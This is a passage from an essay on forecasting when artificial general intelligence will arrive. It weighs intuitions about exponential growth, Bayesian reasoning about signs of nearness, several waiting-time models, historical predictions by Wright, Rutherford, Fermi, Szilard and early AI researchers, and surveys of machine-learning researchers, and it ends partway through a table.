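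The error was larger when growth was faster. Explaining exponential growth to the participants beforehand didn't improve their answers, and people whose daily work involved growth processes did no better than the others. This last result suggests that working with a fast-growing quantity, as AI insiders do, doesn't by itself give anyone a feel for where it will be in five years.

For example, suppose AI models can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. After two years it will have doubled six times, to 64 hours. Someone who saw it grow by one hour in the first four months and expected the same increase every four months would predict only seven hours. They would be badly wrong even though they had paid attention and had the right figures.

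But this finding only partly applies to AI forecasting. It is about intuitive guesses, and many people who forecast AI use a calculator or a log-scale chart, where exponential growth is a straight line. Whether it applies also depends on which measure they follow. For the same models, METR's time horizon grows exponentially while Epoch's index has been rising by a roughly constant number of points a year, so people who think in terms of the index have no exponential growth to underestimate.

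Someone who has learned to expect exponential growth can overestimate future progress, because such growth eventually slows. Dario Amodei openly reasons in terms of exponential growth. In a 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" was a few years away. Wagenaar and Sagaria's finding that people underestimate exponential growth doesn't show whether he is overestimating AI progress.

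### Getting used to it

People also get used to change. Frances Moore and colleagues studied this with the weather in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019). They used more than two billion Twitter posts and local temperature records from the continental United States to measure how often people talked about the weather when it was unusually hot or cold for the place and time of year. As an extreme temperature recurred over several years, people stopped remarking on it. Their idea of normal weather seemed to be based on the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier.

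The researchers also measured how positive or negative the posts were. Unusual temperatures still made people unhappy after they had stopped mentioning them, so people hadn't become comfortable with the extremes.

A moving baseline can hide a change of almost any size. Suppose a town warms by 0.03°C a year and its people compare each summer with the ones they remember from about five years before. The difference will be 0.15°C after ten years and still 0.15°C after fifty, when the town has warmed by 1.5°C. Moore and colleagues used climate models to project warming against such a baseline and found that it would be hard to distinguish from zero for the rest of the century.

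AI users seem to do something similar, as when fluent conversation stopped impressing them. But nobody has measured how old their baseline is, and it may be much more recent than the one for weather. Change should also be easier to notice in AI than in weather, because new models come with names and launch dates, and anyone who has kept an old transcript can compare it with a new one.

Even with a moving baseline, people might well notice progress speeding up, at least until they get used to the new pace. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every seven months, a user who compares each model with the best one from a year earlier will always find that it handles tasks about 3.3 times as long. Every year will seem equally impressive, as Seth's remark about exponential curves implies. If the doubling time falls to four months, the ratio rises to eight. Amodei claims that progress has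 sped up, which is easier to sense than how much progress remains.

The people closest to the work should also have the shortest baseline for comparison. At the slower rate, an engineer who tries a new internal version every month would see the length of the tasks it can complete rise by about 10% each time. Someone who gave up on chatbots in 2023 and tried one again in 2026 would find that length had grown more than thirtyfold. They would know far less than the engineer about how the model works or what it still can't do, but they may get a better sense of how much has changed.

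## When a sign of nearness carries information

Suppose the engineer and the returning chatbot user both come away feeling that AGI is close. Whether they should change their forecasts depends on how likely they would be to feel this way if AGI were near, and how likely if it were far off. The feeling is evidence only to the extent that these probabilities differ.

### How far a feeling should move an estimate

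Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, where a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9:

*odds after the sign = odds before the sign × (chance of the sign if AGI is near ÷ chance of the sign if AGI is far)*

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of one leaves the estimate unchanged, a higher ratio raises it, and a lower ratio reduces it.

In an example with invented figures, a researcher starts with a 10% probability that AGI is "near", meaning within two years, and calls anything later "far". She looks at the problem and thinks "I don't see how to do it". Researchers in this example think this 80% of the time when AGI is near and 95% of the time when it is far. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.84, so her estimate falls from 10% to about 8.6%. Yudkowsky was nearly right about this thought, which carries a little information but not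 enough to justify moving a forecast by decades.

Losing the thought should change a researcher's estimate much more. On the same figures, she sees how to build AGI 20% of the time when it is near and 5% of the time when it is far. Seeing how is therefore four times as likely when AGI is near, which would raise her probability that it is near from 10% to 31%. So a feeling that nearly everyone has nearly all the time can be very weak evidence even though its absence is strong evidence. This is why Yudkowsky could make an exception for Fermi in the last months before the reactor ran. The exception is weaker in a field where people often wrongly think they see how to do it, because the 5% would then be higher.

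Now suppose she notices that her colleagues are excited. If they would be excited with probability 0.9 when AGI is near and 0.6 when it is far, her estimate rises only to about 14%. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, it rises to 50%. The difference comes entirely from how often people get this excited when AGI is far off. Marcus's complaint that he has heard promises of imminent success for a quarter of a century is a claim about that frequency. It deserves more attention than whether people would be excited if AGI were near, since they obviously would be.

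A year without excitement is also evidence, and with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, it should lower her estimate from 10% to about 2.7%. Before she knows which kind of year it will be, she should give excitement a 63% chance, and excitement would raise her estimate to 14.3%. Her expected estimate after the year is therefore 63% of 14.3 plus 37% of 2.7, or about 10%, which equals her estimate before it. The commenter on *Seek Fair Expectations of Others’ Models* who objected to explaining away every success called this rule conservation of expected evidence.

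If ten colleagues are excited and each became so independently, she can multiply ten ratios of 1.5 together, which gives about 58 and raises her estimate to 87%. If they had all listened to the same podcast, she has seen only one sign and should stay at 14%. Most real cases are somewhere in between, and it's hard to tell where from outside. Because the range is so wide, anyone who forecasts from the mood of a field needs to know who has been talking to whom.

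Nobody has seen AGI arrive before, so people can't look up the right probabilities for it. They have to derive them from some idea of how AGI will come about, even if they never state that idea.

### The twenty-sided die

In a reply to *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a commenter imagines rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up, which takes 20 rolls on average. Past failures don't make a 1 more likely on the next roll, so even after fifty of them the expected wait is still 20 rolls. Just before he rolls the 1, the commenter will still expect to need 20 more rolls, though he will need only one. He can predict this in advance but can't do anything about it, and he thinks everyone should study the example until they see why nothing is wrong with this.

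The commenter is almost certainly Scott Garrabrant. Another participant calls him Scott and says he leads the Agent Foundations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that published Yudkowsky's essay. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) credits Garrabrant with reorganising the Agent Foundations agenda in 2017.

Mathematicians call a process like this memoryless, meaning that the expected remaining wait is the same no matter how much time has passed. If AGI arrives this way and the expected wait is twenty years, "twenty years away" is the correct forecast every year until it arrives.

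Someone replied that Garrabrant had the mathematics wrong because the expected value of a twenty-sided die is 10.5, but that is the average number the die will show, not the average number of rolls it takes to get a 1. The same reply correctly calculated that a 1 is more likely than not to have appeared by the fourteenth roll. The median wait is shorter than the average because a few very long waits pull the average up. Two people who agree about the die can therefore give different answers, 14 and 20, depending on whether they report the median or the average. Even with an average wait of 20 rolls, the chance of a 1 in the next two is nearly 10%.

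I think the critic's better objection is right: people can study AI and learn what to expect, which they can't do with a die. The die example shows that a constant expected wait can be reasonable, but whether it is reasonable for AGI depends on what work remains and how much people know about it.

### Three ways to be twenty years away

Here are three invented models in which AGI is, on average, twenty years away at the start.

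In the step model, AGI needs five breakthroughs and everyone knows which ones. Each takes four years on average, though the timing is random. Every breakthrough shortens the expected wait by four years, from 20 years to 16, 12, 8 and finally 4.

In the last-breakthrough model, breakthroughs also come every four years on average, but nobody knows how many it will take to reach AGI. Each has a one-in-five chance of being the last one needed. The expected number still to come is therefore always five, and the expected wait stays at 20 years no matter how many breakthroughs researchers have already made.

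In the unknown-rate model, AGI has a constant but unknown chance of arriving each year. Beliefs about that chance follow a gamma distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate, with a shape of 2 and a rate parameter of 20 years. The expected wait is the rate parameter divided by the shape minus one, so it starts at 20 ÷ (2 − 1) = 20 years. Each year without AGI adds one year to the rate parameter, so after ten years the expected wait is 30 years. Waiting makes AGI seem further off because a long wait is more likely if the problem is hard.

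| Model | Expected wait at the start | Expected wait later | Chance of AGI within two years, at the start and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five known steps | 20 years | 4 years, after four steps | under 0.1%, then 39% |
| One-in-five chance that each breakthrough is the last | 20 years | 20 years, after any number of breakthroughs | 9.5%, then 9.5% |
| Unknown rate | 20 years | 30 years, after ten years without AGI | 17%, then 12% |

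All three forecasters would have said "twenty years" at the start, but the probability they gave to AGI within two years ranged from almost nothing to about one in six. An average wait is therefore a poor summary of a forecast for anyone worried about the next two years.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used the unknown-rate model to forecast AGI. He treated each year since 1956, when AI research began at a conference at Dartmouth, as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The simplest version, Laplace's rule of succession, starts by treating every chance from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1 in n + 2, so 64 years of failure give 1 in 66. But as Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out, under this rule the people at Dartmouth would have had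 to give AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten.

Davidson instead based the starting chance on other ambitious technologies. In one version, it is 1 in 300 for the first year. After 64 years without AGI, it falls to 1 in 364, and the chance of AGI over the following sixteen years falls from about 5% to about 4%. Decades without AGI hardly matter to someone who expected it to take centuries, but they matter more to someone who started out optimistic and unsure. In an example from Epoch AI, a chance of 1 in 100 falls to 1 in 200 after 100 failures, or only to 1 in 110 if the forecaster was more confident in the original figure.

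A trial can also be defined by growth in computing power instead of by calendar year. Davidson tried counting each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system as a trial, so a doubling is about 70 trials. This raised his central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4% to 15%, because he expected computing power to grow fast. So a year that feels ordinary to everybody could still account for a large share of the total chance of AGI if companies are spending heavily. If AGI doesn't come, all those trials count as failures.

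One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the approach useless because there is no clear "first trial" at building AGI to which one could assign a sensible probability. In an appendix, Davidson answers a similar objection, that AI research isn't really a series of independent trials, by arguing that the method only requires the resulting spread of dates to be reasonable to believe. That answers the objection about independence, but the result still depends heavily on the starting probability, which he admits is highly subjective. His favoured range is 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

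### What each view assumes

Yudkowsky's view that nothing will feel different closely fits the last-breakthrough model. He wrote that after the next breakthrough "we still won't know how many more breakthroughs are needed", which implies a likelihood ratio near one. This holds even if the number of breakthroughs needed is fixed and not a matter of luck. If AGI took exactly five and four were done, a person who didn't know the total would still be right to reason as if each new one might or might not be the last.

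Christiano's gradual run-up is a version of the step model with many small steps. Small steps make the approach easier to see. They also make the date easier to forecast, because delays and lucky breaks tend to cancel out. With random timing, one step averaging twenty years has a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 20 years. This falls to about 9 years for five steps averaging four years each, and to about 4.5 years for twenty steps averaging one year each.

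People who think insiders can sense AGI coming also rely on the step model, but they assume that only insiders can see the step count. When Brockman said in the spring of 2026 that OpenAI was 70 to 80% of the way there, he was assuming that the total distance was known. That percentage has no meaning in the last-breakthrough model. If he did know the distance, his impression would be far more informative than an outsider's calculation, and Epoch AI accepts that Davidson's method makes no sense once people know what fraction of the work they have done.

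Sceptics who are sure that AGI is forty years off need that knowledge too. Such certainty would also be a kind of warning. In *Seek Fair Expectations of Others' Models*, Mowshowitz wrote that AGI reliably forty years away "would be quite the fire alarm".

All three describe the wait for an event, so they don't fit the view that AGI has no moment of arrival. People who hold that view can still apply them to a narrower event, such as the first AI to do a particular job unaided, and will get a different wait for each job.

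### Telling the models apart

The best test is to list what AI still lacks and see how the list changes. If the step model is right, the list will get shorter as researchers cross items off. If they keep finding that AGI needs something nobody had listed, the last-breakthrough model looks better. People started asking for other things once AI could hold a fluent conversation, which seems to favour the last-breakthrough model. But they may have been changing the standard unfairly, and a list can only settle the question if its author agrees beforehand to be bound by it.

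Counting breakthroughs can also help. Suppose four have happened and AGI hasn't arrived. This was certain under the five-step model and had a probability of 0.8⁴, or 41%, under the last-breakthrough model, so it favours the five-step model by about 2.4 to 1. If a fifth breakthrough comes and there is still no AGI, the five-step model is ruled out, while that outcome had a probability of 33% under the last-breakthrough model. In practice, supporters of the five-step model would probably revise the number of steps to six, and with each such revision they would in effect be conceding that they don't know the number.

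A long history of failure is evidence against a high constant chance of AGI arriving each year. If the chance had been one in twenty every year since 1956, AGI would have had a 97% probability of arriving by now. So someone who thinks it hasn't arrived and puts the chance at one in twenty today should probably also think that the chance has risen. It could have risen because researchers have completed some of the steps or have far more computing power. Either way, the process isn't memoryless over the whole period, even if it is hard to tell one year from the next.

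A rising measurement, such as METR's time horizon, is weaker evidence for the step model than it looks. It shows that something is accumulating, but a forecaster can't get an expected wait from it without also saying what level would amount to AGI. The last-breakthrough model also allows for impressive progress without the crucial breakthrough.

Davidson found a case where the choice of model makes little difference. His versions in which AGI needs several achievements in sequence gave lower chances of AGI in the first decades of AI research but similar chances for 2036. The 2036 chances were similar because he assumed nothing about how many of the achievements researchers had made by 2020, and a sequence of steps doesn't help a forecaster much if nobody can tell how many are done.

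### Surprise without error

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she gives a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. Suppose she correctly gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving each year. She will be surprised in the year it arrives, because she gave a 95% chance that it wouldn't, but she will not have made a mistake. With a process like the die, every well-calibrated forecaster will be surprised in the same way, and anyone who seemed to see the 1 coming was lucky.

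Yudkowsky suspected that the best forecasters of past technologies said "Could be tomorrow, could be decades" both when the technology was a day away and when it was decades away. That is the right forecast for the die. In the step model, someone who still says it with four of the five steps done is ignoring what they know, and will be more surprised than they should be when the technology arrives. So we can't tell from an expert's surprise whether they forecast perfectly or ignored the evidence.

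A forecaster's whole record is more informative than the year of arrival alone. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance every year, a rival gives it 50%, and it arrives in the sixth year. Judged on that year alone, the rival looks ten times better. But the rival's forecasts gave the full sequence, five years without AGI and then its arrival, a probability of 1.6%. The other forecaster's gave it 3.9%, so the whole record favours, by about two and a half to one, the forecaster who was surprised.

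## What people close to earlier breakthroughs expected

Yudkowsky's main historical evidence is that Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi misjudged how close their own breakthroughs were. Both stories have a solid basis, but Yudkowsky leaves out what each man was reacting to and makes Fermi sound more certain than he was.

### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

At an Aéro-Club de France dinner in November 1908, Wilbur Wright confessed to having told his brother Orville in 1901 "that man would not fly for 50 years". The brothers made their first powered flight in December 1903. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* lists the remark.

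The figure comes from Wilbur's memory of a conversation seven years earlier. Fred Kelly's 1943 biography, which Orville authorised, has him saying a thousand years instead. Either way, he was expressing how he felt after a bad summer. The glider the brothers tested at Kitty Hawk in 1901 produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published tables, and it sometimes swung the wrong way when Wilbur tried to turn. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel and made their own tables, and their 1902 glider flew well. So Wilbur felt furthest from success just after the tests that exposed the main error. This supports Yudkowsky's point about feelings, but Wilbur would probably have given a much more hopeful answer a year later.

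People further from the work were more pessimistic. In 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take "from one million to 10 million years". In France, belief in such a machine was at its "lowest ebb", according to Dayton History Books, until the engineer Octave Chanute gave a talk there about the Wrights' gliders.

People also doubted the Wright brothers for years after their first flight. By October 1905 the brothers had an aeroplane that could fly figures of eight and stay up for half an hour, but American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly* says they were still unknown to the press and public. The brothers then stopped flying until 1908. Some Europeans believed them and invited them over, according to Historic Wings' *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance* (2016), but it took the brothers more than two years to ship an aeroplane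 to France. The Henry Ford's *The Wrights* attributes the doubts to their secrecy, which also kept copycats away. Wilbur ended the doubts in 1908 by flying in public near Le Mans.

Wilbur was also a poor judge of his rivals. In a letter of 1 January 1908 (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*), he stood by his prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. He noted with some satisfaction that three French aviation enthusiasts had predicted two years earlier that the French would surpass the Wrights within three months. Twelve days later, Henri Farman flew a circle of more than a kilometre in France. This was far short of a half-hour flight, so whether Farman refuted him depends on what counts as solving the problem. But although Wilbur knew more about flying than anyone alive, he couldn't tell how close other people were.

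### What Rutherford meant by "moonshine"

Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told the British Association in September 1933 that anyone who expected to get useful energy from atoms was talking "moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes the full sentence, which limits the claim to what was possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". Two days after the speech, a telegram printed in New Zealand's Evening Star (*MARSH OF SCIENCE*, 1933) left out this qualification and said that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine.

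The context doesn't fully excuse Rutherford, though. An editors' note to Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, cites a biography in which Rutherford says "we are not likely ever to be able to" control commercially valuable atomic energy.

Rutherford had good reason to dismiss the method he knew. His laboratory had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in 100 million hit its target. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the experiment used roughly six million times as much energy as it released.

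Rutherford was less certain than he sounded. Around 1930 he had told the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that work on the nucleus might one day matter to the country's defence. In 1936 he said that neutrons opened up "new possibilities", if someone could find a way to produce slow ones in quantity using little energy.

By 1933 scientists had been arguing about atomic energy for three decades. In 1924 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected people to harness it, but only after they had travelled to the Moon. The physicist Ernest Lawrence called it "purely a matter of marksmanship". In 1936 Niels Bohr said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become". The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky had written in 1922 that people would certainly harness atomic energy, perhaps soon and perhaps after a century. Yudkowsky suspects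 the best forecasters would have said almost exactly that, and few people could have planned around such a forecast.

Badash and colleagues conclude that the optimists were all counting on better versions of known processes. Those processes would not have produced the outcome the optimists correctly predicted, and the sceptics were right about every method they examined. Nobody foresaw fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits into two large pieces, until Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the chemical evidence in Berlin in December 1938. This resembles the last-breakthrough model, because nobody could count the remaining steps while an essential one was unknown.

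Physicists had already seen signs of fission without recognising them. Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in the mid-1930s and thought they might be making new, heavier elements. When Bohr heard the correct explanation, he struck his forehead and said, "Oh, what fools we have been!"

### Fermi's 10%

By early 1939, Fermi was at Columbia University in New York. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in the city, realised that if a splitting uranium nucleus released neutrons, they could split other nuclei and start a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. He wanted physicists to keep this from Germany, and asked Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, to speak to Fermi.

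In Szilard's account, Rabi told him that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi then went to ask Fermi what he meant. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could be made. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if they might die of it.

Yudkowsky reports that Fermi "voiced 90% confidence" that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. That number follows from what Fermi said, but the description isn't quite fair. Fermi gave a 10% chance that a chain reaction was possible, and only after Rabi pressed him for a number. He was also guessing at a fact about uranium, not at how many years a reactor would take to build. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for Yudkowsky's co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, keeps the 10%. All these versions depend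 on Szilard's memory, which he recorded on tape about two decades later.

Fermi changed his mind quickly after the conversation, which took place around 1 February. On 3 March, Szilard and a colleague, Walter Zinn, detected the neutrons, and Fermi confirmed them in a separate experiment. Together with a French team's results, these tests indicated that about two neutrons came out for each one absorbed, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*. By mid-March Fermi was briefing the US Navy. His team started a chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942, three years and ten months after he had called it a remote possibility. Yudkowsky also believed that Fermi had later put net power from fission fifty years away, but he had lost the citation.

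Fermi's forecast is weaker evidence than Wright's that experts can't see what is coming. A 10% forecast can be well calibrated even if the event happens, and Fermi dropped his estimate once he had a measurement.

Others reacted differently to the same news. John Dunning, also at Columbia, wrote "Here is real atomic energy!" in his notebook on 25 January. In Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer first offered a proof that fission couldn't happen. A few hours later he saw the evidence on a colleague's oscilloscope, and he was soon talking about bombs. In April, Bohr argued that nobody could make a bomb because it "would take the entire efforts of a country". The United States later made one with an effort close to that scale.

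American newspapers wrote repeatedly about the possibility of an atomic bomb in 1939, and Badash and colleagues say that no literate person that year needed to be unaware of it. But most physicists thought building one was a job for the next generation. That changed in the spring of 1940, when Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in Birmingham that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of the rare isotope uranium-235, rather than the tons estimated earlier. By the middle of that year, American physicists were withholding their results, so the public knew that a bomb might be possible but had no way to learn that it was getting close.

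### Could anyone have known to believe Szilard?

Szilard had thought of the chain reaction more than five years before he argued with Fermi. In September 1933 he read a newspaper report of Rutherford's speech and was thinking about it as he crossed Southampton Row in London. He realised that if some element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it would sustain a reaction. One neutron would lead to two, then four, and after eighty doublings there would be about a million billion billion.

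In the spring of 1934 Szilard applied for a patent, which he later assigned to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. His application named uranium and thorium among the elements that could release energy by breaking apart. But he had the most hope for beryllium, which can't sustain a chain reaction. An incorrect published figure for the mass of helium had misled him.

Szilard got little help. Rutherford more or less threw him out of his office after hearing an early version of the idea, which used charged particles and was plainly impractical. Two other British physicists, G. P. Thomson and Patrick Blackett, were unenthusiastic. Szilard wanted to test all 92 known elements and thought £2,000 would be enough. Chaim Weizmann, a chemist and the leader of the Zionist movement, tried to raise the money and failed.

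By the end of 1938 Szilard had ruled out another candidate, indium. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. Hahn and Strassmann found their evidence of fission that same month. When Szilard heard about it in January, he telegraphed London to cancel his letter.

Szilard gave up on the chain reaction just as fission was discovered. His case supports Yudkowsky's argument better than Fermi's 10% estimate does, because Szilard had foreseen the chain reaction, had worked on it for years and badly wanted to know whether it was possible.

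Leo Szilard's colleagues had fair reasons to doubt him. He was new to nuclear physics, his original scheme was hopeless, and he had chosen the wrong element. He had a gift for acting early. He left Berlin in 1933 on an empty train, and the next day the Nazis stopped the same train, now overcrowded, and interrogated everyone on it. But an acquaintance in 1934 could not easily have told good judgement from luck, and plenty of other people were excited about atomic energy for bad reasons.

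But they could have assessed Szilard's argument without trusting his judgement. The Russian physicist Lev Landau made the same point in 1934, saying that if anyone found a neutron reaction that released more neutrons, "one is all set". The only open question was whether any element reacted this way, and testing for one was cheap. Suppose a colleague had given Szilard's search a 1% chance of success. Spending £2,000 on it would have been like spending £200,000 on a certain discovery, which is very little for a new source of energy. Michael Polanyi, a chemist whom Weizmann consulted, did think someone should do the experiment. The experiment might still have failed, since Fermi's group had tested uranium and misread the results.

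### Simon, Minsky and the Go programmers

AI's founders were as close to their subject as Wright and Fermi were to theirs, but they made the opposite mistake and expected success too soon. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written one of the first programs to prove theorems in logic, predicted in a 1957 talk that within ten years "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion". It took forty years. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon wrote that machines "will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work" that a man can do, but no machine could do that by 1985.

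Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him, so the 1967 sentence is more reliable evidence. That prediction was wrong on any ordinary reading, since a generation later researchers were still struggling to get machines to recognise everyday objects.

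Forecasts for the board game Go erred in the other direction. After Deep Blue's win at chess in 1997, Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and keen Go player, told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, "maybe even longer". In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, told *Wired* that it might take ten years, but that he didn't like to make predictions. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Coulom's knowledge of the field made him much more accurate than Hut, but he was extrapolating from the work of small teams like his own, before DeepMind brought in the resources that Christiano thinks explain AlphaGo's jump.

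| Who | When | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur Wright | 1901, as he recalled in 1908 | No human flight for 50 years | He and Orville flew in 1903 |
| *New York Times* | 1903 | A working flying machine might take 1 to 10 million years | The Wrights flew that year |
| Three aviation enthusiasts in France | About 1906 | France would surpass the Wrights within three months | It had not done so two years later |
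| Wilbur Wright | January 1908 | Rivals would need at least five years | Farman flew a one-kilometre circle that month |
| Ernest Rutherford | 1933 | No useful atomic energy by known means | True of those means; fission found in 1938 |
| Leo Szilard | 1933–34 | A chain reaction, if the right element exists | Correct, though he gave up in December 1938 |
| Niels Bohr | 1936 | Useful atomic energy looked ever more remote | Chain reaction in 1942 |
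| Enrico Fermi | February 1939 | 10% chance of a chain reaction in uranium | He achieved one in 1942 |
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | 1957 | A computer chess champion within 10 years | 40 years |
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines able to do any human work within 20 years | Not by 1985 |
| Marvin Minsky | 1970, disputed | Average human intelligence in 3 to 8 years | Not by 1978 |
| Piet Hut | 1997 | Perhaps 100 years or more until computers win at Go | 19 years |
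| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | Perhaps 10 years until computers win at Go | Under 2 years |

### The trouble with famous examples

People remember these forecasts because they were so wrong. If the people closest to 1,000 breakthroughs had judged the timing well in 950 cases, a writer looking for embarrassing quotations would still have fifty to choose from. The Wright and Fermi stories show that such mistakes can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

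We also can't use these anecdotes to estimate a likelihood ratio for an expert's "fifty years", because sceptical forecasts that proved right aren't funny and so rarely get retold.

The research group AI Impacts took a more systematic approach, searching 37 technological trends for sudden jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its previous course. Nuclear weapons caused one of the largest jumps. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as strong as TNT. In an earlier post, Grace (2015) put this at something like 6,000 years of progress in one step, and called such jumps historical exceptions.

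Ten jumps in 37 trends probably also overstates how common such jumps are, because the collection is not a random sample. Discover reported that AI Impacts was offering $50 to $500 for strong examples of abrupt progress. The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researcher draws through the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a huge steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing steadily, but 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth had been accelerating as the data suggested.

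A sudden jump in performance need not surprise the people who work on a technology. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, cut the time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace points out that someone following the trends could have seen this coming. Rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds, and a rocket has to be extremely fast to cross an ocean unpowered for most of the way. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner, but several teams had been preparing to attempt it for a newspaper prize. Planes had been improving for years, and the record for crossing the Atlantic jumped once they could fly that far.

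Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, turned out to work at higher temperatures than experts expected. Physicists understood the standard theory of 1957 to rule out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. Within a year or so of a 1986 discovery of superconductivity in an unexpected kind of ceramic, they had a material that superconducted at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero. As with fission, they had reasoned well about the mechanisms they knew, but there was another they didn't know about.

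A single case can support several lessons. In the comments on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one person argues that the sudden arrival of nuclear weapons was due in large part to scaling up uranium and plutonium production, as well as to the physics. Another replies that it is a mistake to "shoehorn" patterns onto the history of technology at all.

Some large projects have finished roughly when their planners expected. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, and NASA did it in July 1969. The Human Genome Project started in 1990 with a fifteen-year plan and announced its completion in 2003. These examples are hand-picked too, and governments had committed a great deal of money to meeting the goals. But the planners could also list most of the work that remained, as in the step model. Rutherford couldn't have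 written such a list in 1933, because it would have had to include fission, which wasn't discovered until 1938.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950. Starting from predictions instead of breakthroughs avoids choosing cases by how they turned out. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Experts' dates were much like everyone else's, and predictions that had already failed were much like those still open. If people say "about twenty years" in every decade, hearing it again should hardly change anyone's estimate.

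Their sample is biased because people with a striking date in mind are more likely to publish it. A typical researcher in 1970 may have had no date in mind, or may have had a much later one than Minsky's and never written it down.

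## How timeline estimates have fared

Surveys can reach researchers who would never have published a forecast on their own. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. If those researchers knew roughly how far off AGI was, their answers should not have depended much on how the question was worded.

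### Every task or every job

Most of the researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2061. A smaller, randomly chosen group estimated when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply, and their forecast reached 50% in 2138. Yudkowsky quotes the two waits as 44 and 121 years, which fits a count from 2017. The paper gives 45 and 122 years, counting from 2016, when the researchers answered.

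A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every job. The researchers' date for machines doing every job should therefore be no later than their date for every task, but it was 77 years later. Yudkowsky concluded that the researchers were giving numbers for something they couldn't estimate.

The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that the group asked about jobs first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named and dated an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, and were asked about all occupations after that. They put the automation of surgery 31 to 46 years away, depending on where they had studied, and the automation of their own job, AI research, 80 to 124 years away. A respondent who had just put the automation of AI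 research a century away could hardly say that every job would be automatable in 45 years.

*High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* reports that the survey team doesn't know what causes the gap. The team mentions two possible causes: the sequence of jobs, and the fact that only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that people may expect some job to stay reserved for humans. But respondents would then have had to overlook the questionnaire's instruction to consider whether automation was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

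Even if the earlier questions caused much of the gap, that would not make either date more believable, because thinking about particular jobs could have made the second group more careful or anchored them to a bad first guess.

The researchers also answered in one of two formats. In the fixed-probability format, they named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-year format, they gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 and 50 years. Both formats measure how the chance rises over time, but the fixed-probability format shortened the typical predicted wait by nearly 30%. Grace and colleagues could not tell which format was more accurate, so they averaged the two.

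Both effects persisted in later rounds. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. A fourth round came out in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives its main results.

| Survey taken | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
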